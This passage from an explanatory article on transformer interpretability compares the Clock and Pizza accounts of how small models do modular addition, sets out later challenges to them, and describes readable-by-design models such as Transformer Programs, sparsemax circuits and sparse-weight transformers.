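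Both models placed the numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, each number would be 30 degrees from the next. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two models used these circles differently:

- The **Clock** algorithm, which they attributed to Model B, adds the two angles. Ten o'clock plus three hours is 300 plus 90 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two vectors. Attention can supply the products, because its weights depend on the input and multiply the vectors it copies.
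- The **Pizza** algorithm, which they attributed to Model A, takes the midpoint of the two vectors. The line from the centre through the midpoint determines the sum, and the MLP reads off which line it is. No multiplication is necessary.

For a candidate answer $c$ and one circle, the output logits have the form

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

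where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On the 12-hour clock it is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself. The network makes up for these weak pairs by using several circles with different spacings. One circle alone gave Model A 33 percent accuracy, and three gave it 91 percent.

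The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output logits on each of Model A's three main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues also trained models that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the models switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider models switched at a larger share.

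Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two published models and examined the inputs to their MLP neurons, grouping the neurons by the circle they respond to. In both models, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variation within a group, and the points filled the disc produced by adding two vectors on a circle. Both models' neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both models as approximating one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences.

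Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. If they are right, Model B's softmax adds little to what constant weights would do, since constant weights are enough to produce the disc. However, the models differ in how strongly their output logits depend on the distance between the two numbers, and the shared disc alone doesn't explain this difference.

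Neither account shows what Model B's softmax does, because both compare separately trained networks. Both models are perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish their methods. The missing test is to put a fixed pattern into Model B without retraining it and see which sums it gets wrong.

### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to build hard selection into the network from the start. A *Transformer Program* is a transformer trained under constraints that allow it to be translated into Python code. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each head attends according to an explicit rule. In a program that reverses a list, every position computes the length minus its own index minus 1, attends to the position with that index and copies its token. In a list of five, position 0 copies from position 4.

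Training needs gradients, so it uses a smooth version of these choices, which a later step makes discrete. That step also tests for hard selection, because a solution that depends on intermediate attention weights will fail once the choices are discrete. Requiring discrete choices rules out some algorithms. For example, a head that must select one position can't add up letters by gradually moving its attention away from BOS.

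Somani's sparsemax model is a milder change, since its heads can still spread their attention. Training with sparsemax instead of softmax raised the loss by 0.063, much more than removing normalization afterwards did. To make the circuit for closing quotes fully checkable, he also had to replace a head with a program. The resulting circuit consists of an early MLP and that head. It provably gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, but a solver found an input outside this set on which it fails.

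For a matching task with square and curly brackets, the sparse circuits he extracted came close to a perfect score, with 255 of 256 correct in one round, but only the full set of 144 heads got every new prompt right. The two tasks differ mainly in their symbols, so this result probably reflects how the network distributes the computation across its heads rather than how hard the task is.

Gao and colleagues instead train transformers in which most of the weights are zero. According to Somani, their circuit for closing strings has the same outline as his, with an early MLP that represents the type of quote and a later head that copies it. Sparse weights leave fewer paths to trace, but the head still uses a softmax to attend to the opening quote among the other tokens. A full explanation therefore still has to include the head's score margins and its fallback, as well as the divisor wherever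 a sparse model keeps its normalization.

Somani also checked simple programs proposed as explanations of two circuits derived from that work. Both programs agreed with every example in their datasets, and the bracket-counting program also agreed over its whole test domain. For the quote program, a solver found a three-token counterexample, a double quote between two exclamation marks. On that input, the program chose a double quote and the network chose a single quote.
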